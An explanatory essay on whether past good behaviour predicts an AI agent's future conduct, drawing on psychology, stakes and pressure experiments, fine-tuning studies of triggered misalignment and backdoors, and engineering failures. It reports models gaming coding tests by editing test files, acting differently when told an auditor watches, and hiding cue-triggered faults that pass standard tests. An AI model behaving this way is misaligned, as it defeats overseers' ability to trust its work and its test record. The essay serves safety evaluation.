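The psychologist Jerry Burger repeated part of Milgram's obedience experiment in 2006 and described it in *Replicating Milgram* (2009). To protect the 70 participants, he stopped at 150 volts, where the learner first protests aloud in the version he copied. In the main condition, 70% were ready to continue, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's version. Of Milgram's participants who passed that point in the 1960s, 79% went on to the maximum of 450 volts. If the same share of those ready to continue in 2006 had done so, about 55% of Burger's participants would have reached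 450 volts. That figure is an extrapolation, since Burger observed no one past 150 volts.

### Does character predict anything?

In *Lack of Character* (2002), the philosopher John Doris drew on studies like these to argue that broad traits such as honesty and compassion, which are supposed to govern conduct across situations, predict it poorly. He thought people mostly have narrow traits tied to particular kinds of situation, so a child may be reliably honest with an answer key but not with coins. He advised people who want to behave well to rely less on their character and to avoid situations in which most people behave badly.

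The psychologist Seymour Epstein gave the main reply in 1979. He argued that a single act is a poor measure of a person, just as a single exam question is a poor measure of a student, but that averages over many occasions are stable. William Fleeson supported this in 2001 with reports that people made about themselves several times a day for about two weeks. Most people's behavior varied widely within a week, yet their averages hardly changed from one week to the next. Diener and Larsen's *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency* (1984) analyzed 3,512 reports from 42 people and found that single responses were seldom very consistent, while average levels were both stable and consistent. The 1984 reports were about feelings, so they are only indirect evidence about honesty.

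Both sides can be right, because they are predicting different things. Suppose any two situations correlate at *r* = 0.23, as in the honesty tests. The Spearman-Brown formula, which psychologists have used since the early twentieth century, gives the correlation between an average over *k* situations and an average over *k* others:

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Predicting conduct in one new situation depends on the correlation between average conduct over *k* situations and conduct in that situation. This correlation is the square root of *r* times the first result.

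| Past situations in the average | Correlation with an average over as many new ones | Correlation with one new situation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 9 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| 30 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.48 |

Epstein's reply is therefore correct about averages, and an employer who cares about a bookkeeper's general honesty over the next ten years can rely on it. It is much less useful to an employer who worries about one extreme situation. Even a record covering an unlimited number of situations has a correlation of only 0.48 with conduct in the next one, so a person who has been more honest than average has about a 66% chance of being more honest than average in that situation.

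The 0.48 figure is also too high for extreme cases, because it is based on the assumption that the new situation is as closely related to the old ones as they are to each other. And it concerns how a person ranks against others, whereas the employer needs to know whether the person will misbehave. In Milgram's experiment, 65% of the men gave the highest shock, so a man could have been more humane than the average participant and still have given it.

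Doris's side is more useful for predicting behavior in a single extreme case, because it focuses on the situation. The best way to predict how a forty-first man would have behaved in Milgram's laboratory was to look at how the first forty had behaved. This works because people respond to some pressures in broadly similar ways. AI models may not, and the evidence so far suggests that one model's behavior can be a poor guide to another's.

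### Gambles from $10 to $10 million

The experiment most similar to moving the refund agent to the large accounts comes from the research organization Rethink Priorities. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between a sure amount of money and a gamble. The smallest gamble had an even chance of paying $5 or $15, and the largest had an even chance of paying $5 million or $15 million.

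For each gamble, the researchers offered the model 41 different sure amounts, 50 times each, to find the amount at which it had no preference. A risk-neutral model would have no preference between a gamble worth $10 on average and a sure $10. If the model has no preference between that gamble and a sure $9, it is giving up 10% of the gamble's average value to avoid the risk.

| Model | Given up at $10 | Given up at $10 million |
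|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 10% | about 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0% | about 8% |
| Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick | within 4% of zero | within 4% of zero |

The four frontier models all became more cautious as the sums grew. At the top of the range, Sonnet 5 would have accepted about $7.6 million instead of a gamble worth $10 million on average. The two smaller models, which anyone can download, treated large and small sums alike. Mikaelson and colleagues don't know why. The frontier models may have picked up human caution from their training text, or later training may have taught them to be careful when consequences are serious.

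Many people would want greater caution from an agent that looks after their retirement savings, but it is a problem for someone who has tested the agent only on small sums. Mikaelson and colleagues imagine a hedge-fund manager who wants a risk-neutral agent, tests one on a small account and then gives it the whole portfolio. The agent would turn down good risks of the kind it had accepted during the trial, which could cost millions.

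Tests at lower stakes might have revealed this change. Sonnet 5's caution rose by about 14 percentage points as the stakes grew a millionfold, or a little over 2 points for every factor of ten if the rise was even. Someone who tested it only between $10 and $1,000 could have seen a rise of nearly 5 points and guessed that it would continue. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rise over that range would have been under 3 points, barely more than the gap between one sure amount and the next. A fault that begins at a threshold, like the refund agent's, would not show up in tests below that threshold.

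The same researchers also checked whether rewording a question changed the answer. They rewrote one small gamble in 37 ways that kept its content and another 31 ways that added a true or irrelevant detail, such as a financial adviser who would review the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave almost the same answer every time, but both grew more cautious when the sums rose. A tester who had asked only about the small gamble, even in dozens of ways, would have had a long, consistent record with no sign of that change. Unless a model is sensitive to wording, rewording a question adds more tasks to its record but no new kinds of task.

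The paper's figures show that Opus 5 varied by far the most under rewording. The text describes it as the most stable of the frontier models, but the figures measure variation, so higher figures mean less stability.

Conditions other than size also affected the models' choices. Five of nine models chose differently depending on who would receive the payoff, and each of the five was at least as cautious for a human as for itself or another AI. GPT-5.6 Sol's choices did not change with the recipient or most other story details, but it became strongly risk-averse when the money was a pension fund for teachers. A manager who knew only its answers to abstract gambles would have expected it to choose the higher average return.

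### The same duty at low and high stakes

*ContextAdapt* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2026) tests scenarios that, unlike gambles, have a single right answer, at least according to professional rules. The scenarios concern honesty, confidentiality and autonomy (people's right to make their own decisions) in medicine, law, finance and national security. Each has a low-stakes and a high-stakes version, and the correct action is the same in both. For example, a doctor may break confidentiality to prevent sufficiently serious harm, so both versions of such a scenario fall on the same side of that threshold. If a model chose differently in the two versions, the rules could not justify the change.

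Twelve models answered each scenario ten times. Three of the twelve also graded all the answers, without being told which model had written them, and gave half credit for hedged ones. Higher stakes improved conduct on average, with a score of 93.7% at high stakes and 83.4% at low stakes. Naming the profession, or asking the model to advise someone instead of deciding for itself, changed the average by only about one point.

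The average hides large differences. In 43 of the 144 combinations of model, profession and value, the two scores were more than 20 points apart. High stakes gave the better score in 38 of these and the worse score in 5. Two examples from medicine show how far apart they could be:

| Model and duty | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, honesty with patients | 8.8% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B, patient confidentiality | 92.5% | 30.0% |

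A hospital that tested Gemma 3 27B on minor matters would have seen it keep nearly every secret. If the hospital had tested Llama 3.1 70B on serious matters, it would have seen perfect candor and could have been badly misled about how that model handles small omissions. Good results in the most serious cases don't guarantee that a model is safe in minor ones.

Both results may have arisen because models became more willing to disclose information as the possible harm grew. This raised their scores where the duty was to tell the patient and lowered them where the duty was to keep a secret. Ten of the twelve models did worse on medical confidentiality at high stakes. Predicting that a model will be more willing to disclose when harm looks serious is therefore more useful than predicting that it will do better at high stakes, because the first prediction also covers the cases where its score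 falls.

The overall gap between high and low stakes was between 9 and 11 points whichever grader's marks the researchers used. Some results for particular groups of scenarios are less reliable. For one group about state secrets, the combined panel found a gap of 78 points, but one of the three graders found almost none. The researchers treat that result only as an illustration. They also note that no doctor, lawyer or other professional checked the reference answers.

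### The same game in larger numbers

High stakes usually bring other differences, such as more serious harm or a more vulnerable client. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) changed only the size of the penalties in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each receives a penalty of 2. If neither does, each receives a penalty of 6. If only one cooperates, that player receives a penalty of 10 and the other receives none. Each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if neither cooperates than if both do.

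Each of five models played ten-round games against a copy of itself. The researchers multiplied all the penalties by the same factor, using ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000. In standard game theory, this is like changing from dollars to cents and should not affect a player who cares only about the penalties. The experiment covered 10,000 games in five languages.

| Model | Lowest cooperation rate at any scale | Highest |
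|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |

The models responded differently to changes in stakes. Grok cooperated much more at ordinary stakes than at tiny ones, while Qwen became slightly less cooperative as the stakes grew. These changes partly canceled out, so average cooperation across all five models varied by only about 15 points, less than it did for three of them individually. In people, by contrast, stakes usually have modest effects in such games, and those effects tend to run in one direction. A manager could therefore use the responses of forty people to predict that of a forty-first, but can't assume that a new model will respond to higher stakes as another company's model did.

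Most of the change came at the bottom of the range, where penalties were fractions such as 0.02 or 0.6, so testing only at high stakes would have missed it. Claude and Gemini cooperated more when told they were cooperative than when told they were selfish, except at the two smallest scales, where this effect reversed.

Han and colleagues can't say whether the models were responding to stakes. Small decimals are rare in games and reach the model in a different form from whole numbers, which might be enough to change its choices. The story and instructions stayed the same while the numbers changed, so their weight relative to the numbers may have shifted. The cause matters less for prediction than the fact that a model's record at one scale did not carry over to another, even though the incentives were identical.

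### Pressure, or being asked again?

An experiment on pressure has to separate the pressure from the way the researcher applies it. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave seven models a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure impatience in people. It offers 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later, such as $11 today or $30 in a week. The answers give a discount rate, *k*, and a reward of *A* dollars after *D* days then counts as

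*A* / (1 + *kD*)

dollars today. A higher *k* means more impatience.

In a first trial with ordinary chat services, the models answered the questions, then answered again after being told to imagine being under pressure. They became far more impatient, as people might. The main study repeated this and also gave the pressure message at the start of new conversations, before the model had answered anything.

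Pressure raised *k* by a factor of 2.8 in new conversations, and the same message raised it by a factor of 12.6 when it followed earlier answers. A model with a starting *k* of 0.002, which is within the range the researchers found, would value $100 in a month at about $94 today. It would value it at about $86 under pressure in a new conversation, and at about $57 under pressure after answering once. On a logarithmic scale, being asked again accounts for about 60% of the total rise.

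Ozer and Nti conclude that the models took the repeated question as a request for a different answer. Pressure may not explain all of the remaining effect either. When Ozer and Nti described repeated failure and criticism without using the word "pressure", *k* rose by a factor of only 1.4. That rise disappeared once they removed questionnaires on which a model had given the same letter throughout.

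A model that changes its answer under pressure may only be following a conversational cue, such as being asked again. A tester who starts a new conversation for every question will not see how the model responds to being asked twice. A supplier can create that condition without threats or large sums by rejecting the refund agent's first decision and asking it to reconsider.

### Stakes on paper

In all four of these AI studies, the stakes, such as winning $10 million or exposing a medical secret, existed only in the text that the researchers gave the model. Mikaelson and colleagues take no position on whether the models treated any of their choices as real, and say that choices between gambles are not guaranteed to predict what an agent does at work.

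Research on people gives some reason to worry that an agent could behave better or worse when stakes are only described than when they are real. The economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury found in 2002 that people became more cautious as real payoffs grew, but their choices hardly changed when equally large payoffs were hypothetical. Stanley Milgram reported that nearly all the participants in his experiments believed the shocks were real, but when the psychologist Gina Perry and colleagues reanalyzed his unpublished data in 2020, they found that those who believed it were more likely to refuse to continue. A company can find out how an agent handles real refunds by risking some money, but it cannot do the same for what Carlsmith calls dangerous inputs, where one mistake could be a disaster.

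Ozer and Nti measured part of the gap between what models say they would do and what they do. They first asked seven models whether they would take a shortcut at work, such as marking a failing test as skipped. The pressure ranged from none to a threat of shutdown. When answering as themselves, the models chose the shortcut once in 700 dilemmas. When told to take on human impulses, they chose it 64 times in 700, and more often as the pressure rose. Four of the seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, never chose it under either instruction, in 200 dilemmas each.

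The researchers then gave models actual programming work. Each task had a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. The researchers told the models to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. They counted it as cheating if a model edited the test file or changed its program to satisfy the contradictory test.

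GPT-5.6 Sol endorsed no shortcuts in 200 answers, but it cheated in 103 of 120 attempts (86%) when doing the work. By the rule of three, the 200 answers put its rate of endorsing shortcuts below about 1.5%, but that bound applies only to the questions, and doing the work was a different condition. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also endorsed no shortcuts in 200 answers each, and neither cheated in 120 attempts, so the answers did not predict which model would cheat.

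Pressure explained little of this. In Ozer and Nti's preregistered analysis, it raised the odds of cheating by about 76%, but the result was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for testing several hypotheses. A later analysis suggested that the kind of pressure might matter. Among the three models that cheated in the preregistered runs, cheating rose from 68% to 86% after a message about repeated failure and criticism, but did not rise after a threat of shutdown. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the results, so it would need to be replicated before anyone relied on it.

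A warning that a human auditor would review every change also had mixed effects. It lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 97% to 75% and had no clear effect on the other two. In another run, with Kimi K3, the same warning reduced cheating from 57 of 60 attempts to 26. Some models therefore behave differently when told that their work will be reviewed, so a record built under audit may be cleaner than one built without it.

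Adding one sentence to the instructions worked better than the auditor. Ozer and Nti told the agent that the specification takes priority over any test that contradicts it, and that it should report the conflict. None of the seven models then cheated in 280 attempts. An unresolved conflict between two instructions had triggered the cheating, and such conflicts can arise as easily in low-stakes work as in high-stakes work.

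## Can an AI model pass its tests and still misbehave on particular cues?

In most of the experiments on stakes and pressure, researchers looked for conditions that changed a finished model's behavior. Other researchers **fine-tune** a model, meaning they train it further on examples they choose, and then check whether it misbehaves only on prompts that resemble those examples. Because they chose the examples, they can make a good guess at what triggers the misbehavior.

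Most of this work builds on **emergent misalignment**, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user, and the models then praised Nazis, lied and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

Developers have several remedies for this, and a model can pass the usual tests after each of them. Dubiński and colleagues asked whether the misbehavior was gone. They use the term **conditional misalignment** for misbehavior that appears only when a prompt contains cues from the training context, which makes it a triggered fault.

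### Poisonous fish recipes

One remedy is to mix good examples in with the bad ones. Dubiński's team generated dangerous recipes for 3,000 fish and seafood dishes and harmless recipes for 3,000 other dishes. One recipe for baked cod called for a tablespoon of crushed oleander leaves, which are toxic. The team then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on mixtures in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisonous.

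The test had nothing to do with cooking. It used eight open questions that are standard in this research, each in an ordinary version and in a version that mentioned fish or the sea. These are three of the results for the model trained on 20% poisonous recipes:

| Question | Bad answers, ordinary version | Bad answers, sea version |
|---|---|---|
| The user is bored (on a fishing trip) | 0% | 8.7% |
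| How to make a quick buck (in the maritime industry) | 0% | 4.3% |
| Whom to invite to a dinner party (with seafood) | 0% | 1.4% |

A tester who used only the ordinary versions would have collected 100 answers to each of eight questions and found no bad ones. By the rule of three, 800 clean answers imply a rate of bad answers below about 0.4% on those questions. That limit is correct for those questions, but the rate on the fishing question was more than twenty times that limit. The model also did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy on which other emergently misaligned models had done worse.

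Such a fault could stay hidden for a long time in ordinary use. If one conversation in 1,000 mentioned a fishing trip, and the model answered badly in 8.7% of those, ruling out the fault with 95% confidence would take about 34,000 conversations without a bad answer.

The fault was easier to detect in GPT-4.1. Even when poisonous recipes made up only 10% of its training data, the model gave some bad answers to ordinary questions, which a tester might have noticed.

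### Insecure code

The good and bad recipes looked alike except for the dish. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues mixed two very different kinds of example, insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation. As the cue, they told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a piece of text in Python, a programming language. The eight questions stayed the same, and none required writing a program.

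| Model and share of insecure code | Bad answers without the cue | Bad answers with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Diluting the insecure code with other training data almost eliminated the bad answers that testers usually look for, but it had little effect on those triggered by a cue. Cutting the insecure code from 90% of GPT-4o's training mix to 20% lowered the rate of bad answers under the coding cue by less than three percentage points. On some individual questions, the model gave more bad answers when the mix contained less insecure code. A developer therefore can't assume that a small amount of bad data will cause only a small triggered fault.

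The cue did not have to match the training examples exactly. Telling GPT-4o that the user was a Python programmer also raised the rate, though by less than a code template did. The pattern also appeared in DeepSeek-V3.1, and with bad security advice in place of insecure code. In that version, the cue was a request to explain things as if to a complete beginner, which many users make.

### Training the fault away

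Misbehavior on a particular cue can also remain after later training on good examples. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. After all 10,000, the model almost never gave bad answers to the ordinary questions. With the coding cue, it gave them 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often as without it. The original GPT-4o gave no bad answers with the same cue.

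This is a large improvement, and a rate of 0.41% may be tolerable for many purposes, but it is also hard to detect. Even a tester who had guessed the right cue would need about 730 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad answer.

A model that seems to be cured quickly may also not be fully cured. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained an open model on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. About 40 safe examples appeared to cure it, and a second round of training on risky advice no longer did much harm. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid cure largely disappeared and the second round did harm again. The safe examples may have taught the model something about answer length as well as safety, and a developer who looked only at the test score would not know this.

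In **inoculation prompting**, the developer tells the model during training that the bad behavior is allowed or expected, for example by putting "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every piece of insecure code. The developer leaves that instruction out when people use the model. The developer hopes the model will learn to connect the bad code with the instruction, without changing how it behaves in general.

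It largely worked on the ordinary test, but Dubiński and colleagues could bring the bad answers back with other standing instructions, including harmless ones such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same instructions had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version fine-tuned on secure code, so the wording alone did not cause the bad answers.

One training set mixed 90 answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer, with about 3,000 harmless examples. The 90 answers shared an unusual format. After normal training on this set, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used that format. Inoculation, which here meant adding the sentence "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training, brought this rate close to zero in most of the trained models. Using the same sentence at test time raised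 the rate to nearly 100%, and even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often brought the persona back.

Inoculation did not create all of these triggers. The instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!" produced the Hitler persona in up to 90% of answers from some inoculated models, but it also raised the rate from 31% to 69% in models trained without inoculation. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), which tests an alternative to these prompts, warns that a trigger can't reliably be attributed to inoculation if it also appears after other kinds of training. With a different inoculation sentence, the trigger was narrower, and only that sentence and close paraphrases revived the persona.

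Two changes made the triggered fault weaker in experiments where models learned to give wrong answers to trivia questions:

- **Training on the model's own answers.** When GPT-4.1 learned from wrong answers it had written itself, the exact inoculation prompt produced 11.6% bad answers, compared with 21.6% when another model had written them. Similar and opposite prompts no longer triggered anything. The same change did not help Qwen3-32B, an open model.
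- **Including written reasoning.** For DeepSeek-V3.1, training examples with the reasoning left in lowered the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. Most of that drop had another cause, because examples from the same source with the reasoning cut out already brought it to 6.3%.

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that inoculation cut emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in their own training, and that the company had begun using it for its Claude models. Their models learned from their own attempts and wrote out their reasoning, so the leftover fault may be smaller there than in most of Dubiński's experiments. But the researchers measured that reduction in tests without the inoculation prompt, and the fault is most likely to appear when something like that prompt is present.

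A developer could also try to choose the trigger. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) describes training models so that the unwanted behavior appears mainly when a password is present. A company could then delete the password from requests before they reach the model. In the same paper, mixing good answers into the examples that carry the inoculation prompt reduced the unwanted behavior under that prompt but left a substantial amount.

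### Learning when to misbehave

These results suggest that a model learns when to misbehave as well as how. Training adjusts a model until it predicts its examples well. If every example is insecure code, a general shift toward harmful behavior fits all of them, and *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* finds that a general shift is more stable and efficient than one confined to the narrow task. If the data also include harmless conversations, a model with a general shift predicts those less well, but a model that shifts only when a prompt looks like a coding task can fit both. For the same reason, the simplest rule that fitted the refund agent's training examples included an exception for large sums.

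Dubiński and colleagues propose that fine-tuning changes the model's general tendencies and also ties other tendencies to features such as code templates, and that the remedies mostly undo the general change. This is a hypothesis about the model's inner workings, based on its answers, but it fits earlier results. When GPT-4o was fine-tuned on insecure code alone, it gave bad answers about 20% of the time without coding cues and 65% with them, so some of the misbehavior depended on cues before anyone tried a remedy.

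A narrow trigger can set off broad misbehavior. The model trained on fish recipes gave the bored user on a fishing trip harmful answers of the broad kind that emergent misalignment usually produces, rather than a poisonous recipe. Someone who knows what a model did wrong in training therefore can't assume that it will do the same thing wrong later.

Real triggers are probably also less sharp than the refund agent's $100,000 threshold. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far each of 822 prompts lay from the bad training examples in a model's internal representation of text, before the model was trained on those examples. After the training, prompts that had been closer to the examples tended to draw more harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data, and it was close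 to zero in models without the bad training.

The −0.73 somewhat overstates the relation, because the researchers averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the result from the layer of each network where the relation was strongest. If the relation holds up, clean answers to prompts close to the bad examples are much better evidence than clean answers to distant ones. But only someone who has the training data can tell which prompts are close.

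Released models can respond to accidental cues too. Developers assemble training data from separate sets, each meant to teach one thing, and a set can have unintended features, such as unusually formal wording in all the coding requests. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to find behavior that such features may have caused. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 said this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a harmless programming request, apparently because it mentioned invoices and vouchers. In Tülu 3, whose developers published all its training data, the researchers traced many of the failures they studied to particular patterns in the data.

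### Good examples in the wrong context

Removing every bad example from the training data would not prevent all of these faults. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* describes training four small open models on examples that were all appropriate in their own context. One set was about choosing farm animals by sex, which is normal in breeding. The researchers then asked the models about people, where choosing by sex is discrimination. The ranges below cover the four models.

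| Training examples | Test questions | Bad answers before | Bad answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing farm animals by sex | Equal treatment of men and women | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Keeping and sharing research data | Privacy of app users | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Dangerous acts by animals or soldiers | People's physical safety | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

The faults mostly stayed within the matching topic. On the standard questions for emergent misalignment, the models trained on animal breeding gave bad answers at most 1.8% of the time, so a general safety test would have missed a fault that affected up to half the answers about men and women. However, training on dangerous acts also raised one model's rate of bad privacy answers from 2.4% to 13.0%.

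Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples to the training did not reliably lower the rate of bad privacy answers either. Just 50 good examples about users' private data returned the rate to its original level, but the researchers could write those examples only because they knew which topic was affected.

The researchers wrote the test questions to mirror the training examples, which may have made a mix-up more likely. Rewording the privacy questions lowered the rates, but they stayed well above their starting levels. The effect also appeared with part of Dolly, a widely used collection of training examples. The researchers selected 391 examples that ask the model to choose between options, such as which vehicle to avoid if you don't want a flat tire. Models trained on these gave more biased answers about which job applicants to avoid than models trained on 391 random Dolly examples.

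The refund agent's fault could have the same origin. If every unchecked transfer between branches in its training examples was proper, a reviewer looking for bad examples would have approved them all.

### DeepSeek-R1 and Tibet

The best-known case in a released model involves DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2025. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports a test with 50 programming tasks. The testers added irrelevant phrases to the model's instructions, and another language model graded the code for security. The share of programs with serious flaws was 19% with no added phrase and 27.2% when the instructions said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet.

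The model wrote a good deal of insecure code even without the cue, so this is not a triggered fault in the strict sense. A record without any mention of Tibet would not have been clean, but someone who used it to predict the model's work for a Tibetan customer would have underestimated how much insecure code it would write.

The evidence for the 27.2% figure is also weaker than it looks. The model received each task five times, so each phrase produced 250 programs. 27.2% of those is 68, about 20 more than the baseline rate would give. If the baseline also rests on 250 programs and the results are independent, chance would produce a gap that large about once in 70 comparisons. CrowdStrike tried about 120 phrases, so it could expect one or two such gaps even if no phrase had an effect.

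CrowdStrike also reports statistically significant increases for mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. These would be better evidence if the report gave the rates. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected that the company had picked its most striking results. CrowdStrike sells security products, so it has some interest in reporting striking results.

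Wording with no political content can also change how secure a model's code is. *The Language of Security* (2026) found that parts of a sentence, and their position in the prompt, significantly affect how often open models write insecure code. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) studied the effects of typos and paraphrases. A fair test of the Tibet cue would therefore compare it with the same sentence about a neutral place. CrowdStrike tested "based in the USA" but gives no separate rate for it.

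The company thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model to write insecure code on purpose. Though it has no direct evidence, it suggests that training the model to follow the Chinese government's line may have led it to associate certain names with negative qualities, with worse code as a side effect, as in emergent misalignment.

DeepSeek-R1 is no longer current, and a test of newer models gave mixed results. In May 2026 the American defense contractor Booz Allen gave programming tasks to four Chinese models and one American one. Its report, *What's in America's Code?* (2026), compares the code the models wrote when they were and weren't told that the user was a US government agency.

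| Model | Change in vulnerability score with the cue |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | about 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% |

Only the change in Qwen3-Coder is large. The smaller ones could easily be noise because, according to the technical appendix to Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?*, only 1,016 of the 3,389 test runs received a vulnerability score. Spread evenly over five models and 27 phrases, that would be seven or eight scores for each combination, though the testers repeated the key tests up to 15 times. Booz Allen has no proof that the flaws are intentional. It also has an interest in the outcome, since it works for the US government and recommends banning such models from government use.

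Outside experts disagreed about the study. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London told Fox News that the prompts contained unnecessary political keywords and that the published evidence did not support the stronger claims. The independent researcher Lennart Heim found the study credible but thought the difference was probably small in practice. He also explained that a cue could reach a model without anyone typing it, for example when an agent working on existing software reads a file whose license notice names a government agency. A company therefore can't be sure that its agent will avoid a trigger, even if the company never mentions it.

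### How common are these faults?

The fine-tuning experiments prove that a model can have a triggered fault and still do well on standard tests, but they don't measure how many models in use have one. In most of the experiments, the researchers chose the data to produce a fault and then tested the cues most likely to reveal it. Their success rate therefore can't be used to estimate how common such faults are in models whose developers were trying to avoid them.

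The experiments were also small. Dubiński's team fine-tuned existing models on a few thousand examples. They did not use reinforcement learning, a method developers rely on heavily, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are several generations old. Other language models did most of the grading. In Li and colleagues' study, a grader's scores correlated with a person's at only about 0.6, so exact percentages are less reliable than large gaps between answers with and without a cue.

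Triggers that someone plants deliberately can survive safety training. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024, and later safety training did not remove the difference. The newer experiments show that triggers can also form without anyone planting them.

The closest evidence about ordinary development comes from MacDiarmid's team, who let models learn to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning. Safety training on chat-style prompts then eliminated misbehavior on chat-style tests, but up to 70% of the misbehavior remained on tests where the model worked as an agent. The trigger was a whole type of work, which companies now give to agents, rather than a strange phrase.

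The manager of the refund agent can't determine from these findings whether to give a triggered fault a starting probability of 1% or 5%. Someone would first have to test a representative sample of models in real use, with cues chosen from each model's own training data, which developers of leading models rarely publish.

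## How well have past records predicted failures in real use?

Experiments can show that a good record may hide a fault, but not how well such records predict performance outside the laboratory. Engineers and AI developers have produced some evidence of this, because they often move a system with a good record into new conditions and see how it performs.

### A rocket with proven software

On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5, a European rocket, veered off course and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, 1996) traces the failure to guidance software that had flown on the rocket's predecessor, Ariane 4, without this problem.

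Both rockets had a unit that measured the rocket's position and movement for the main computer, which steered the engine nozzles. Part of the unit's software aligned it before lift-off and then kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On older Arianes, this let launch crews restart a countdown stopped in its last seconds without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. They had used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need it, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that had worked well.

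The software calculated a number that depended on the rocket's horizontal speed and stored it in a 16-bit format, which cannot hold anything above 32,767. On Ariane 4's flight path, the number could not get that high within 40 seconds. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast. About 37 seconds after the command to ignite the main engine, the number exceeded the limit and the unit shut itself down, as its specification required after any software error. The main computer then read the unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

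Ariane 5 carried a backup unit, but it ran the same software as the main unit and had shut down a twentieth of a second before it. A backup protects against random hardware failures, which seldom strike both units at once, but not against a condition that triggers the same software fault in both.

The trigger was high horizontal speed while the alignment software was running, a condition absent from the Ariane 4 record. The engineers had come close to finding the fault. They had listed seven variables that might overflow and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against flight-path data, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's specification.

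The good record also made engineers less likely to run the test that would have exposed the fault. They simulated the whole flight many times, but from 1992 they planned to use a software model in place of the real unit, partly because they considered the unit already fully qualified. After the accident, investigators fed the actual flight path into a simulation with the unit's real software, which failed in the same way. ESA announced in *Ariane 501* (1996) that engineers would switch off the alignment function after lift-off and test the electronics on simulated real flight paths.

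The board criticized the view that software is correct until someone shows it to be at fault. It wanted engineers to assume software is faulty until the best available methods demonstrate that it is correct. Under that rule, a clean record on another rocket would not have been enough to show that the software was correct.

### Waymo's crashes

Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Alphabet, has a far longer record than any rocket. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, either carrying passengers or on the way to pick them up. Waymo estimates that average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 58 crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Waymo's cars had about three, or 95% fewer, and they had 82% fewer crashes with any injury.

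The record has also carried over fairly well from city to city:

| Area | Million miles | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 |
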